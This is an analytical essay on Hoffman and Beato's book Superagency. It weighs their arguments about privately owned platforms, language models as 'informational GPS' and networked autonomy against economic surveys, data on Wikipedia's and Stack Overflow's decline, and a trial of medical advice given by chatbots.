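# Private commons, informational GPS and networked autonomy in Hoffman and Beato's Superagency

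## The book, its authors and what they mean by agency

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* is a book about artificial intelligence (AI) by Reid Hoffman, an American technology investor, and Greg Beato, a writer on technology and culture. Authors Equity, a New York publisher, released it on 28 January 2025. In an introduction and eleven chapters, Hoffman and Beato argue that AI can give people more control over their lives, provided that very many people can use it themselves and its makers keep correcting it as they learn from that use.

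Two days after the book's publication, Hoffman gave a lecture titled *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025) at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. He sorted opinion about AI into four camps. "Doomers" think AI may turn on humanity and want to stop it. "Gloomers" think AI is inevitable and will go badly, with heavy job losses. "Zoomers" want as much AI as possible, as fast as possible. Hoffman calls himself a "bloomer" and wants to speed the technology up while being "smart about risks".

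### The authors and their interests

Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn in 2003 and joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion (GeekWire, 2026). Beato has covered technology and culture since the early days of the Web, and his work has appeared in more than 100 publications, according to his Simon & Schuster author page. The libertarian magazine Reason lists him as a contributing editor on his author page.

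The introduction, which Rufus Griscom posted in *What Could Possibly Go Right?* on publication day, is in Hoffman's voice alone. In it, Hoffman sets out his stakes in the industry. He sat on PayPal's founding board, co-founded LinkedIn and sits on Microsoft's board. He gave money to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. He led the first round of investment in its for-profit arm in 2019 and served on its board from that year until early 2023. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, the maker of a chatbot named Pi, with Mustafa Suleyman, and he invests in other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. He does not mention in the introduction that Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, while Hoffman was a Microsoft director, and struck a licensing deal with Inflection, reportedly worth $650 million according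 to GeekWire.

Hoffman grants that some readers will say this record disqualifies him, because it gives him a lasting incentive to talk up AI's benefits and play down its dangers. He replies that he invests because he believes AI can do people a great deal of good, not the other way around. Seeing the progress up close has strengthened that belief, he says, and wanting the technology to succeed gives him a reason to watch for its dangers.

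This fairly answers a charge of insincerity, but it does much less to answer a charge of bias. Even a sincere investor gains when other people adopt the investor's view, and has little reason to look for evidence against it. Earlier in the same introduction, Hoffman remarks that groups are "generally adept at rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good". He also cited potential conflicts with his Greylock investments and with Inflection when he resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023. None of this refutes anything in the book, but where the case rests on Hoffman's word for what he has seen inside the industry, a reader needs other evidence as well.

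Hoffman still has most of these interests in 2026 and has added others. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'* that Hoffman is an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and that he has "a vested interest" in the opinions he offers about AI companies. His nonprofit foundation owns the OpenAI shares, and Goldman (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* that, according to a spokesperson, any gain on them will go to his philanthropic work.

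Hoffman is leaving Microsoft's board, as Bishop (2026) reported from the company's proxy statement in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*. His term ends at the shareholder meeting, which Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page lists for 8 December 2026. He wants more time for Manas AI, a company he co-founded to discover cancer drugs. In September 2026 he announced that he was becoming an advisory partner at Mosaic Ventures, a London firm that now describes AI in Europe as its sole focus. Dina (2026), in *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner*, points out that Hoffman has invested in Mosaic since it began and that Mosaic has invested in Manas. Even without the Microsoft seat, he stands to gain or lose about as much from AI as he did when the book came out.

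### Agency and superagency

In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, a version of the book's introduction that appeared as a separate essay, Hoffman defines agency as "our ability to make choices and exert influence on our lives". Choice and influence usually go together, but a person can have one without much of the other. Someone may choose freely among options that change nothing, or get a great deal done through a system that makes most of the choices.

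Superagency is the authors' word for what happens when very many people gain a powerful technology at once and each also benefits from the others' use of it. Reid Hoffman's website puts it more briefly, describing people as benefiting from "their own new superpowers—and everyone else's too". The review *Superagency* (November 2025) quotes a passage of the book in which individuals with AI "begin to operate at levels that compound through society". As Beato clarified on the podcast Keen On America, the word is unrelated to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

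Hoffman's usual illustration is the car. A person who buys one gains agency because they can travel further. In a radio interview, Marketplace's *"Superagency" explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he explained that the buyer gains again when other people buy cars, because doctors can then drive out on home visits. At the Council on Foreign Relations he added the clearest example, a sick grandparent or child who cannot travel. These patients benefit from the doctor's car without owning one or being able to drive.

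Economists would call the patient's gain a spillover. Such gains are real, but spillovers can also be harmful. The neighbour whose car helps in an emergency may also run somebody over, and Hoffman told Marketplace that driving is among the most dangerous things most people do each day. Wide ownership makes a shared benefit possible, but who receives it depends on what the owners do. A doctor who can drive may visit more sick people, or may move the practice to a richer district and leave the old patients behind.

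### Fears about AI as fears about agency

Hoffman and Beato describe both the worries about AI and its benefits in terms of human agency. People worry about what companies do with their data, about being misinformed and about losing their jobs, and Hoffman told the Council that "all of these things are human agency concerns". He added the fear of killer robots when speaking to Goldman.

For example, a worker who loses a job also loses income and the choices it allowed. A voter who believes a false report still chooses, but on the basis of false information. A company or government that knows a great deal about someone has more ways to steer that person.

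This framing is attractive because it puts losses and gains on one scale, so a technology can take some agency away and still leave people better off. Hoffman told Goldman, for example, that the car reduced people's agency to ride a horse down the street and increased their agency to go further. The comparison works because the same person can give up the horse and take the car. With jobs, the person who loses is often not the one who gains, and the definition of agency gives no way to weigh a bookkeeper's lost career against a thousand customers' cheaper accounts. Hoffman acknowledges the losses. He told Goldman that the transition to a new general-purpose technology is always painful, and that the task is to get through it with as little pain as possible.

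Privacy fits the scheme less well than jobs do. Many people would object to a stranger reading their letters even if the stranger never acted on them. They would have a complaint even though their choices and influence were unchanged.

### Iterative deployment

Hoffman and Beato recommend iterative deployment to get the gains from a technology while limiting the harm. This means releasing it to the public in steps and correcting it based on how people use it. They take the term from OpenAI, which uses it for its own approach to releasing products. They argue that nobody, including experts and regulators, can predict everything people will do with a new tool, so developers can discover some faults and unexpected benefits only by releasing it and watching how people use it.

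Hoffman and Beato argue against the strong form of the precautionary principle, which would hold back a technology until its makers had proved it safe. Hoffman told Marketplace that a driver who insisted on zero risk would never get to the supermarket. He does want some rules in advance against the use of AI by rogue states, terrorists and criminals, because the harm could be extreme. For most other risks he prefers monitoring and discussion, with companies ready to show the government what dangers they have tested for and what they found.

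Cars are again the model. Manufacturers sold them, people saw what went wrong, and the authorities eventually required seatbelts over the industry's objections. Hoffman tells this at the Council on Foreign Relations as a success, and in the end it was one. It was possible because crashes were visible, investigators could establish what had killed the victims, each crash harmed only a few people, manufacturers could fit belts to the next year's cars, and somebody outside the industry had the power to insist. Learning from use is a much worse approach when a harm builds up slowly, cannot be traced to its source, or cannot be undone.

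Hoffman accepts this in one case. He is wary of companies publishing the weights of powerful models, the numbers that make a trained model work, because anybody could then adapt a copy to give advice on making anthrax, and the developer couldn't recall it. A model that runs on its maker's own computers is easier to correct. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to pull two models after someone found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Lichtenberg reports that Hoffman allowed that there might be a legitimate security reason, but objected that the government had followed no stated principle. His objection illustrates a point the seatbelt story leaves out, that correction after release needs an authority people trust and rules for when it should step in.

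### The argument from past fears

Hoffman and Beato draw much of their confidence from history. Their introduction opens with technologies that frightened people when they were new. Fifteenth-century critics of the printing press warned that it would spread heresy and misinformation and weaken the authority of clergy and scholars. People feared that the telephone would replace visits in person and make friends too transparent to one another. Critics blamed the car for breaking up families, since single men were saving for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 Time magazine reported that labour experts believed automation would swell the ranks of the "permanently unemployed", and by the mid-1960s congressional subcommittees were holding regular hearings on the mainframe computer as a threat to privacy and free will.

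Hoffman then points out that American unemployment is lower than it was in 1961, and that computers and smartphones brought an age of individualism where critics had expected regimentation. He and Beato argue that people are making the same predictions about AI, and that the record gives reason to doubt those predictions.

The introduction covers technologies that became, in Hoffman's phrase, "mainstays of modern living", and a list of successes cannot show how often a feared invention turns out well. In the interview with Goldman, Hoffman names cigarettes and opioids as products for which it is harder to let the market choose. Some of the old fears were also correct. He told the Council that nearly a century of religious war followed the introduction of the printing press. People who expected upheaval were right, and the benefits that Hoffman rightly credits to printing, including modern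 science and medicine, came too late to comfort them much. While drafting the book, he asked AI systems to criticise it as a historian of technology would, and their main criticism was that he was too simple about the steam engine. He replied on Marketplace that a historian would take 400 pages to cover what he does in four. That is reasonable for an illustration, but it makes the steam engine weaker evidence.

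Even if every past alarm about a new technology had been false, the present alarm about AI could still be right. That record would lower the odds somewhat, but the rest would depend on what AI does. Hoffman and Beato themselves report that those who warn about AI consider it different from earlier technologies because it already simulates parts of human intelligence and may soon act with complete autonomy, in ways that do not match human intentions. This is the strongest objection to comparing AI with earlier technologies. A press prints what a printer sets, and a car goes where a driver steers it. The doctor's car, for example, helped patients because a doctor was driving. Every increase in the power of these machines therefore increased some person's power, but this no longer holds for a system that sets its own course.

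Hoffman asks what will become of human agency once AI systems can replace people entirely, and whether that is a reason to slow down. He thinks it is a reason to hurry, so that more people help shape the technology. Companies and countries compete, agreements to hold back are hard to reach and harder to keep, and anyone who abstains leaves the work to others with different aims. When Goldman suggested that humanity could decide how much pain to accept, Hoffman answered, "I've never seen it happen." He may be right about that, but the history was meant to show that the fears are overdone, and AI could be impossible to stop even if the fears were correct. When Marketplace asked about the pessimism, Hoffman agreed that the real question is whether this time is "uniquely different", and said he hopes the difference will be that people have learned from earlier transitions.

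### The three arguments

If history cannot settle the matter, the case has to rest on how AI would enlarge agency, which three of the book's chapters address most directly. In the fourth, "The Triumph of the Private Commons", Hoffman and Beato argue that privately owned platforms, which many people use in exchange for their data, create value that users help to produce and widely share. In the seventh, "Informational GPS", they argue that large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, can guide people through complicated information as satellite navigation guides them through streets. In the ninth, "Networked Autonomy", they argue that a person's freedom can grow through connection with others and shared systems. Hoffman had already approached liberty through the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in a newspaper essay,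 *Don't fear AI* (2024).

Each argument depends on the one before it, so a weakness in an early one affects those that follow. Platforms supply the tools, the tools guide individuals, and many well-guided individuals benefit one another, as the doctor with a car benefits the patient without one. If a platform's owner can profit by working against its users, the platform's guide may lead them somewhere they did not choose to go, and millions of people following it would spread the error among themselves as efficiently as the benefit.

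## Private commons: do company-owned platforms create shared value?

Hoffman and Beato use "private commons" to mean platforms that a company owns or runs and whose users help create and maintain the resources they share. Someone who corrects a shop's opening hours on an online map, or answers a stranger's question on LinkedIn, adds something other users can use, while the company supplies the software and computers. Hoffman and Beato liken such platforms to Wikipedia and see them as close to public infrastructure. In Every's podcast interview *How to Prepare for AGI According to Reid Hoffman* (2025), Hoffman makes the wider claim that private commons will benefit society.

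### A commons with an owner

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, as with street lighting. An online map meets the second condition, since a million people can look at it at once, but not the first, because its owner can close an account, start charging or shut the map down.

Wikipedia is closer to what most people mean by a commons. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the servers, while volunteers write the articles and settle most disputes over them. A free licence lets anyone copy the whole encyclopedia and continue it elsewhere. A group of Spanish-speaking volunteers did so in 2002, fearing that Wikipedia would start to carry advertising. According to 404 Media's *How Wikipedia Will Survive in the Age of AI*, hardly anyone has replicated the model despite its success. This supports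 Hoffman and Beato's case, because for many services the realistic alternative to a company-owned platform may be no platform.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users governed themselves. Continuations' *Privacy, Power and the Commons* lists her eight principles for managing a commons, including clear boundaries for the group, rules that suit local conditions, and a way for people who live under the rules to take part in changing them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, which she studied, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers voted on their rules, and a local official fined those who broke them.

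Users of a private commons help govern it when they report abuse or moderate a group, but the company writes the rules and can overrule them. Hoffman and Beato's term is therefore a fair description of who contributes and who benefits, but a poor one of who governs, which was Ostrom's main subject.

### The exchange of data for services

The argument for the private commons has four steps. Users contribute content and data, often as a by-product of something they wanted to do anyway. The company pools these contributions and uses them to improve a service, which it usually offers for free. Users get more from the service than they give up. The company doesn't gain at their expense, because data, unlike ore, can be used again. Hoffman and Beato conclude that the exchange is more like farming than mining.

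Chatbots also work as a private commons. Developers learn from people's conversations where their models fail, and they can use those conversations to train the next version, which then serves everyone.

The fourth step is right that collecting data takes nothing away from users, but it gives too little attention to how the data can harm them. A company's record of someone's search for a divorce lawyer, for example, can hurt that person if it reaches a spouse or an employer. Whether users come out ahead therefore depends on the third step, which economists have tried to measure.

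### Putting a price on free services

Consumer surplus is the value a user gets from a product beyond what they pay for it. A free service has no price to start from, so economists ask people how much money they would want to give it up.

In a 2019 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked large online samples of Americans to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a sum of money. The economists varied the sum from person to person to find the amount at which half the users would accept. Church reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management that this amount was $17,530 a year for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. For free music services it was only $168, according to ITIF's *How Digital Services Boost Consumer Welfare* (2023).

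In the more reliable form of these experiments, which Brynjolfsson (2025) describes in lecture slides, participants know they may really lose access. Researchers can enforce that for a single service such as Facebook. They can hardly enforce a promise to avoid every search engine for a year, so the largest figures come from hypothetical questions. Those figures also measure the value of search as a whole. Someone who would want $17,530 to live without any search engine might switch from Google to a rival for very little.

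The same economists have since applied the method to generative AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from it in 2024, when the main developers took in roughly $7 billion in US revenue from it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) puts the yearly surplus at $116 billion in mid-2025 and $172 billion in early 2026.

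For the latest figure, they surveyed 2,000 American adults in March 2026 and asked whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. They calculated an average of $124.50 a month from the answers. Multiplying that by 115 million users and twelve months gives the $172 billion. They compare this with the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on the leading developers' products in 2025, and conclude that users capture most of the gains.

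The total may be too low, since 12% of respondents refused the top offer of $500 and the calculation leaves out any value above that amount. But the typical user gains much less than the average suggests. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, and in a smaller survey in December 2024 the figure was 52 cents. A minority who value the tools very highly pull up the average. If every user valued them at the 2026 median, the yearly surplus would be about $16 billion, a little more than those worldwide sales.

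These estimates support Hoffman and Beato on the third step better than one might expect, because they already reflect some of the loss of privacy. A user who dislikes handing over data will accept less money to leave. But the method can't measure harms users don't know about, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out wider effects on society, such as the loss of expertise.

### When leaving alone is the problem

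Surveys of this kind ask each person to leave while everyone else stays. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth showed in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) that this makes a great difference for a social network. They asked American college students how much money they would want to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using them. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so by the usual measure both products made them better off.

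The economists then asked about a case in which the other students at the university would deactivate too. Users were now willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. Students without accounts would have paid even more to see the others leave. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the product did not exist, but they used it largely because being the only one without it was worse.

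In Hoffman and Beato's account of superagency, each person benefits when other people use a technology. Here other people's use did harm, and the standard measure counted that harm as a benefit, because fear of missing out raises the amount a person must be paid to quit.

The result comes from a particular group of students and concerns social networks, so it may not carry over to AI. A chatbot can explain a tax form to someone even if none of their friends have ever used a chatbot. But a similar trap could arise where people compete. A student graded against classmates who write with AI, or an applicant competing with a hundred letters polished by AI, may feel unable to stop using it even if all of them would rather go back to working without it.

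### Who decides and who gains

Suppose a platform has a million users who each value it at $300 a year and pay nothing, so their total surplus is $300 million. The owner makes a $100 million profit from advertising. The owner then adds more advertisements and collects more data, which makes the platform worth $100 less to each user and earns the owner another $50 per user. The users' surplus drops to $200 million, and the owner's profit rises to $150 million.

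The two sides together have lost $50 million, and users would have stopped the change if they'd had a vote. They stay because the best rival is worth only $150 to them. An economist who surveyed them afterwards would still find a large surplus, bigger than the owner's profit. That surplus is measured against having nothing, whereas the owner's power over users depends on how much worse the next-best option is.

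Users may stay with a platform even when a rival would suit them as well. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment on web search and found that many Google users liked Microsoft's Bing more than they had expected after being paid to try it. When the researchers changed users' default search engine to Bing, many never switched back, apparently through inattention. Asking users to choose a search engine barely raised Bing's share. Whoever sets the default therefore has considerable power over users who are formally free to leave.

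In a review of a book on AI by his fellow economist Maximilian Kasy, Autor (2026) considers the objection that all this is true of any product, and that nobody demands a say in how a company makes breakfast cereal. Kasy answers with a comparison to the enclosure movement, which turned commonly held land into private property. A buyer could be happy with the wool from an enclosed field, but that did not help the villagers who had once grazed their animals there.

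Guggenberger (2026) argues in *The Platform Property Paradox* that platforms dominate mainly because of how property rights work online, and that technology did not make this inevitable. He would cut back the owners' rights and expand digital commons. Weaker rights would also reduce the incentive to invest, which matters for AI models that cost a great deal to train. But a legislature can let a company profit from a platform and still require it to let users take their data elsewhere. Utah did this for social media in 2025, according to Tillemann's *Charting a Third Way for AI*.

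### Extraction or farming

The best-known attack on the exchange of data for services comes from Shoshana Zuboff, a social theorist and emeritus professor at Harvard Business School. Zuboff (2020), in *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, defines surveillance capitalism as an economic order that claims "human experience as free raw material". She argues that companies collect far more data than they need to run their services, use the rest to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions, mostly to advertisers. Since a prediction is worth more when it comes true, the companies also have a reason to nudge people towards the predicted behaviour. Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, adds that the whole system rests on extracting data secretly.

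Hoffman and Beato answer this kind of criticism with a comparison to farming, in which users and companies cultivate something together and both benefit. Beato gave another answer on Keen On America, where he applied the argument from past fears to surveillance.

The surplus studies make it hard to argue that users get nothing. But they don't answer Zuboff's point about secrecy, because people can't put a price on uses of their data that they don't know about. The farming comparison also leaves out who owns the land. A sharecropper may prefer the arrangement to having no land to work, but the landlord sets the terms and can change them next season.

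Zuboff's criticism fits AI less closely than it fits social media in one respect. A quarter of the users Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed had a paid subscription, and a company that earns its money from subscriptions has less need to sell predictions about its customers, though this is less true if it also sells advertising.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang raises a different objection in a 2023 New Yorker essay that Hoffman and Beato reportedly quote. He points out that American output per person has almost doubled since 1980, while median household income has lagged far behind. Personal computers and the internet spread during those years, so Chiang concludes that the wealth they created went mostly to a tiny group at the top.

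The timing alone can't show that computers were responsible, since trade, taxes and the decline of unions also affected wages. Hoffman and Beato could also reasonably reply that household income leaves out free services. A family with free maps, video calls and an encyclopedia is better off than its income suggests, although it can't pay the rent with them. In the AI surveys, the median user gains less than $140 a year, so the benefit missing from income statistics is also very unevenly spread so far.

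### New terms and new owners

LinkedIn's members contribute to the private commons by writing the profiles, posts and comments that make the network worth visiting. In September 2024, American members discovered a new setting, on by default, that allowed LinkedIn to train generative AI on their data. LinkedIn had begun the training before it updated its terms. Members could opt out of future training, but could not undo the training already done.

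LinkedIn at first excluded members in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies use personal data. It extended the training to them in November 2025, after giving notice and again with the setting on by default. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that, when Europe was passing the GDPR, he had seen it as a message to the AI industry to go elsewhere. But European members got an extra year and advance warning because of regulators, although they had no vote, and neither did members elsewhere.

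Members may well benefit from the result, for instance by getting better help with writing a profile. Those who know about the opt-out also have a real choice. But given what Allcott and colleagues found about defaults in web search, LinkedIn could expect many members to leave the setting unchanged whether or not they approved of it.

Users would have even less say if a platform's owner went bankrupt. If a company that offers AI companions failed, a buyer might want the records of its customers' conversations, which can be very intimate. Regulators might object and a court might set conditions, but the chats would be among the assets the company could sell.

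Users who want to keep talking to the same character might welcome the transfer. They helped make the platform worth buying, but they never owned it, and the money from a bankruptcy sale goes first to creditors. If Wikipedia's foundation failed, anyone could lawfully copy the articles and continue the project, but users of the companion service would have to rely on a judge and the promises of a new owner they didn't choose.

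### What chatbots do to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

AI companies also draw on commons they don't own. They trained their models on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once asked there.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that Wikipedia's human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year, which it attributed to AI answers and to people looking for information on social media. According to *Mining the commons*, the bandwidth used to download images and video from Wikimedia's sites has risen 50% since January 2024, and automated scrapers account for 65% of the most expensive traffic. The foundation pays for this traffic mostly with small donations from readers. Open Future's *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026) describes the relationship with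 AI companies as a broken social contract. Volunteers and donors mostly start out as readers, so a lasting fall in readership would eventually leave fewer people to write the articles and pay for them.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, calls the possible result a "dark commons". *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes this as a world of "answers that no longer show their sources, and sources that never see their readers". An 8% fall is far less severe than that outcome.

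Stack Overflow has suffered much more. In a 2024 paper, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were of little use. They estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these other sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced and new users both posted less, and the quality of posts did not noticeably change, so ChatGPT had replaced more than the easy or repetitive questions.

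The programmers who left were presumably getting faster answers, which gave each of them more agency. But an answer on Stack Overflow stays on a public page for the next person with the same problem and for anyone who wants to train a model, whereas only the user and the company have the answer from a chat. Vincent, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, calls this a "quasi-enclosure". The value still reaches the public as long as companies train on those chats and sell the resulting models at a price most people can afford, but the companies are free to stop doing either.

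## Informational GPS: do language models help people find their own way?

Hoffman and Beato first compared large language models (LLMs) to satellite navigation in "Informational GPS", an essay for Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers*, a September 2024 collection on AI and democracy. They reused the title in *Superagency*. In their comparison, the user chooses the destination and the model helps them get there.

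### How GPS became a public tool

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites that broadcast very precise time signals. A receiver works out its position from how long the signals take to arrive. GPS began as a military system, and President Reagan opened it to private use in 1983. For security reasons, the government made the public signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) ended the practice from midnight on 1 May and promised civilian users positions up to ten times more accurate.

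Companies then built navigation devices and apps on a free public signal. The essay, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes at length on his blog, credits a government that treated private enterprise as a "strategic asset for achieving public good". Hoffman and Beato want AI to spread similarly, through tools that people can try for themselves.

The usual figure for the benefits of GPS, about $1.4 trillion by 2017, comes from a study sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Economic benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) estimate the gains for the United States alone and recommend treating the result as a "rough order of magnitude". Wladawsky-Berger describes the whole sum as the value of location-based services, but in a briefing of the same title O'Connor and Gallaher (2019) attribute only 16% of it to those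 services. About half came from telecommunications, where wireless networks rely on the satellites' precise timing. Another 24% came from systems that companies use to direct and monitor their vehicles.

This breakdown is good evidence that people put an open technology to valuable uses that its makers did not foresee. Streaming video to phones, for example, was not a reason for opening GPS in 1983. The breakdown is weaker evidence that guidance gives individuals more control. When a delivery firm tracks its vans, it gains a great deal, but its drivers may have less say over their routes.

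### A tenant with an eviction letter

The essay compares LLMs to GPS, which tells people where they are, what is nearby and how to get where they want to go. LLMs do something similar with information. Suppose a tenant two months behind on rent receives a letter telling her to leave within 14 days. She first needs to know where she stands, and a model can explain that the letter is a notice from her landlord, not a court order, and that in most places only a court can order her out.

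Next she needs to know what help and legal options are available. There may be a legal-aid office, a rent-relief fund, or a rule that lets tenants stop the case by paying what they owe. She may also have a defence if the landlord has neglected repairs. Finally, she needs a route to the outcome she wants. If she wants to stay, the model can list the steps with their dates and draft a letter offering to pay in instalments. If she would rather leave and get her deposit back, it can plan that instead.

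The comparison is most convincing here. The tenant already had these options but could not use them because she did not know about them or could not follow the legal language. A good lawyer would probably serve her better, if she could afford one and reach one before the deadline.

In his newspaper essay on liberty, Hoffman adds that the user stays in charge. A driver can ignore the app's instruction to turn left, and the app will work out a new route to the same destination. A ChatGPT user can likewise redirect the model with new instructions. If her sister offers a loan, the tenant can type that in and get a different plan.

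### Errors that do not show

Hoffman and Beato concede an important difference between GPS, which deals in objective positions, and LLMs, each of which has what they call its own "information planet" that depends on its design and training data. Two working GPS receivers on the same street corner agree, but two models may give the tenant different deadlines. They go further in a passage from the book quoted in People Matters' *Is AI expanding human agency or outsourcing it?*, writing that models have "no grounded model of the world". Models have improved a great deal since then and make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones can be just as hard to see.

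The freedom to ignore directions is most useful to someone who can tell when they are wrong. A driver whose app leads towards a river can see it through the windscreen. But if a language model tells a tenant that she has 14 days to reply to the court when she has five, the answer won't look odd to her. She asked because she didn't know the rule, so she is badly placed to check the answer, and she may discover the mistake only when the court rules without her.

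Recalculating has a similar limit, because a chatbot usually has only what the user tells it, while a GPS receiver detects a missed turn by itself. If the tenant does not mention that her lease has already run out, she may get a sensible plan that assumes it is still in force.

### A trial of medical advice

Hoffman lists understanding an ageing parent's diagnosis among the good uses of ChatGPT. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested a similar use with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios, named possible conditions, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of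 three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

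Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Models also suggested correct conditions that users left out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and only a third of these suggestions were correct. Unlike a GPS, which has the user's location, the models often lacked information about the user's situation, and users often could not tell which suggestion was correct.

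In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Some users steered a conversation away from a model's mistake, as Hoffman would expect.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether the public will benefit as much. A model that asked its user questions, as a doctor does with a patient, could probably close much of the gap. Real patients would also be more frightened than people acting out a scenario, and would know more about their own symptoms. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how well people do with AI today, but it is a strong reason to test people and models together, because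 the models' own scores did not predict these results.

### Who sets the route

Until 2000, the US government, which owns GPS, deliberately gave the public less accurate positions than the satellites could provide. President Clinton ended the practice that year, but the government could still resume it. According to the government's page *Selective Availability*, officials decided in 2007 to buy the next generation of satellites without the ability to degrade the public signal, which made the change permanent. After that, users depended much less on the government's promise not to interfere.

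Chatbot users still have to trust the chatbot's owner. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users, and promised that they would not influence the answers. Even if the company keeps that promise, an owner can affect advice in other ways, for instance by changing which sources a model favours or how readily it recommends seeing a lawyer.

If a less scrupulous company took money from a lender, its chatbot might give the tenant clear directions to an expensive loan and leave out the relief fund. She could check the answer against another company's chatbot, but she would first need a reason to doubt it. The owner of a private commons already sets the terms of use, and here the owner also influences what users choose.

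### From map to driverless car

The GPS comparison fits a chatbot that answers one question at a time better than an agent that carries out a long task by itself. *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, on a map that a recent model made for him. The model made hundreds of small judgement calls "without me understanding the choices or having a chance to weigh in". The process was too long to be worth following, though Mollick could still ask for changes afterwards.

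This is more like riding in a driverless car. The passenger names the destination and can change it on the way, but does not decide what happens at each junction. That may not matter when the product is a map that its owner can check and correct. But an agent that negotiated with the tenant's landlord overnight might admit to a debt she disputes or accept a moving date she would have refused, and by morning it might be too late for her to overrule it.

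Hoffman and Beato anticipated part of the problem. In a passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes from the essay, they warn that as models become more reliable and fair, people may "cede more and more of our decision-making" to AI, or others may do so for them, often without their consent or knowledge. Better technology therefore does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking.

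Their answer is to design AI around individual agency and give people direct access to tools they can use in open-ended ways. This would help the tenant if her landlord or the housing office used AI to make decisions about her. But it would do less about her habit of accepting whatever her chatbot proposed. People Matters objects that many users already seem to be delegating decisions just to get their work done.

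Much depends on what people ask for. *The map-reduce is not the territory*, a blog post that also compares AI to GPS, recommends using AI as an adviser and warns that people who take complete instructions from it will usually get something usable but bland. Mike Caulfield, who writes about how people judge online information, would change the chatbots too. *Mike Caulfield in The Atlantic* reports that he wants them to lay out a map of human knowledge and opinion for people to navigate. He points out that turn-by-turn directions get drivers to their destination without teaching them the geography.

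### What people can do once the tool is gone

Dependence is reliance on a tool that leaves a person less able, or less willing, to judge or act without it. Good results with the tool don't rule out dependence, so researchers have to take the tool away and test people again.

Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers in a 2020 study. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found a steeper decline among those who had used GPS more in the meantime. Heavy users did not seem to have taken up GPS because of a poor sense of direction, which makes it more likely that GPS caused the decline, but 13 people are too few to be sure.

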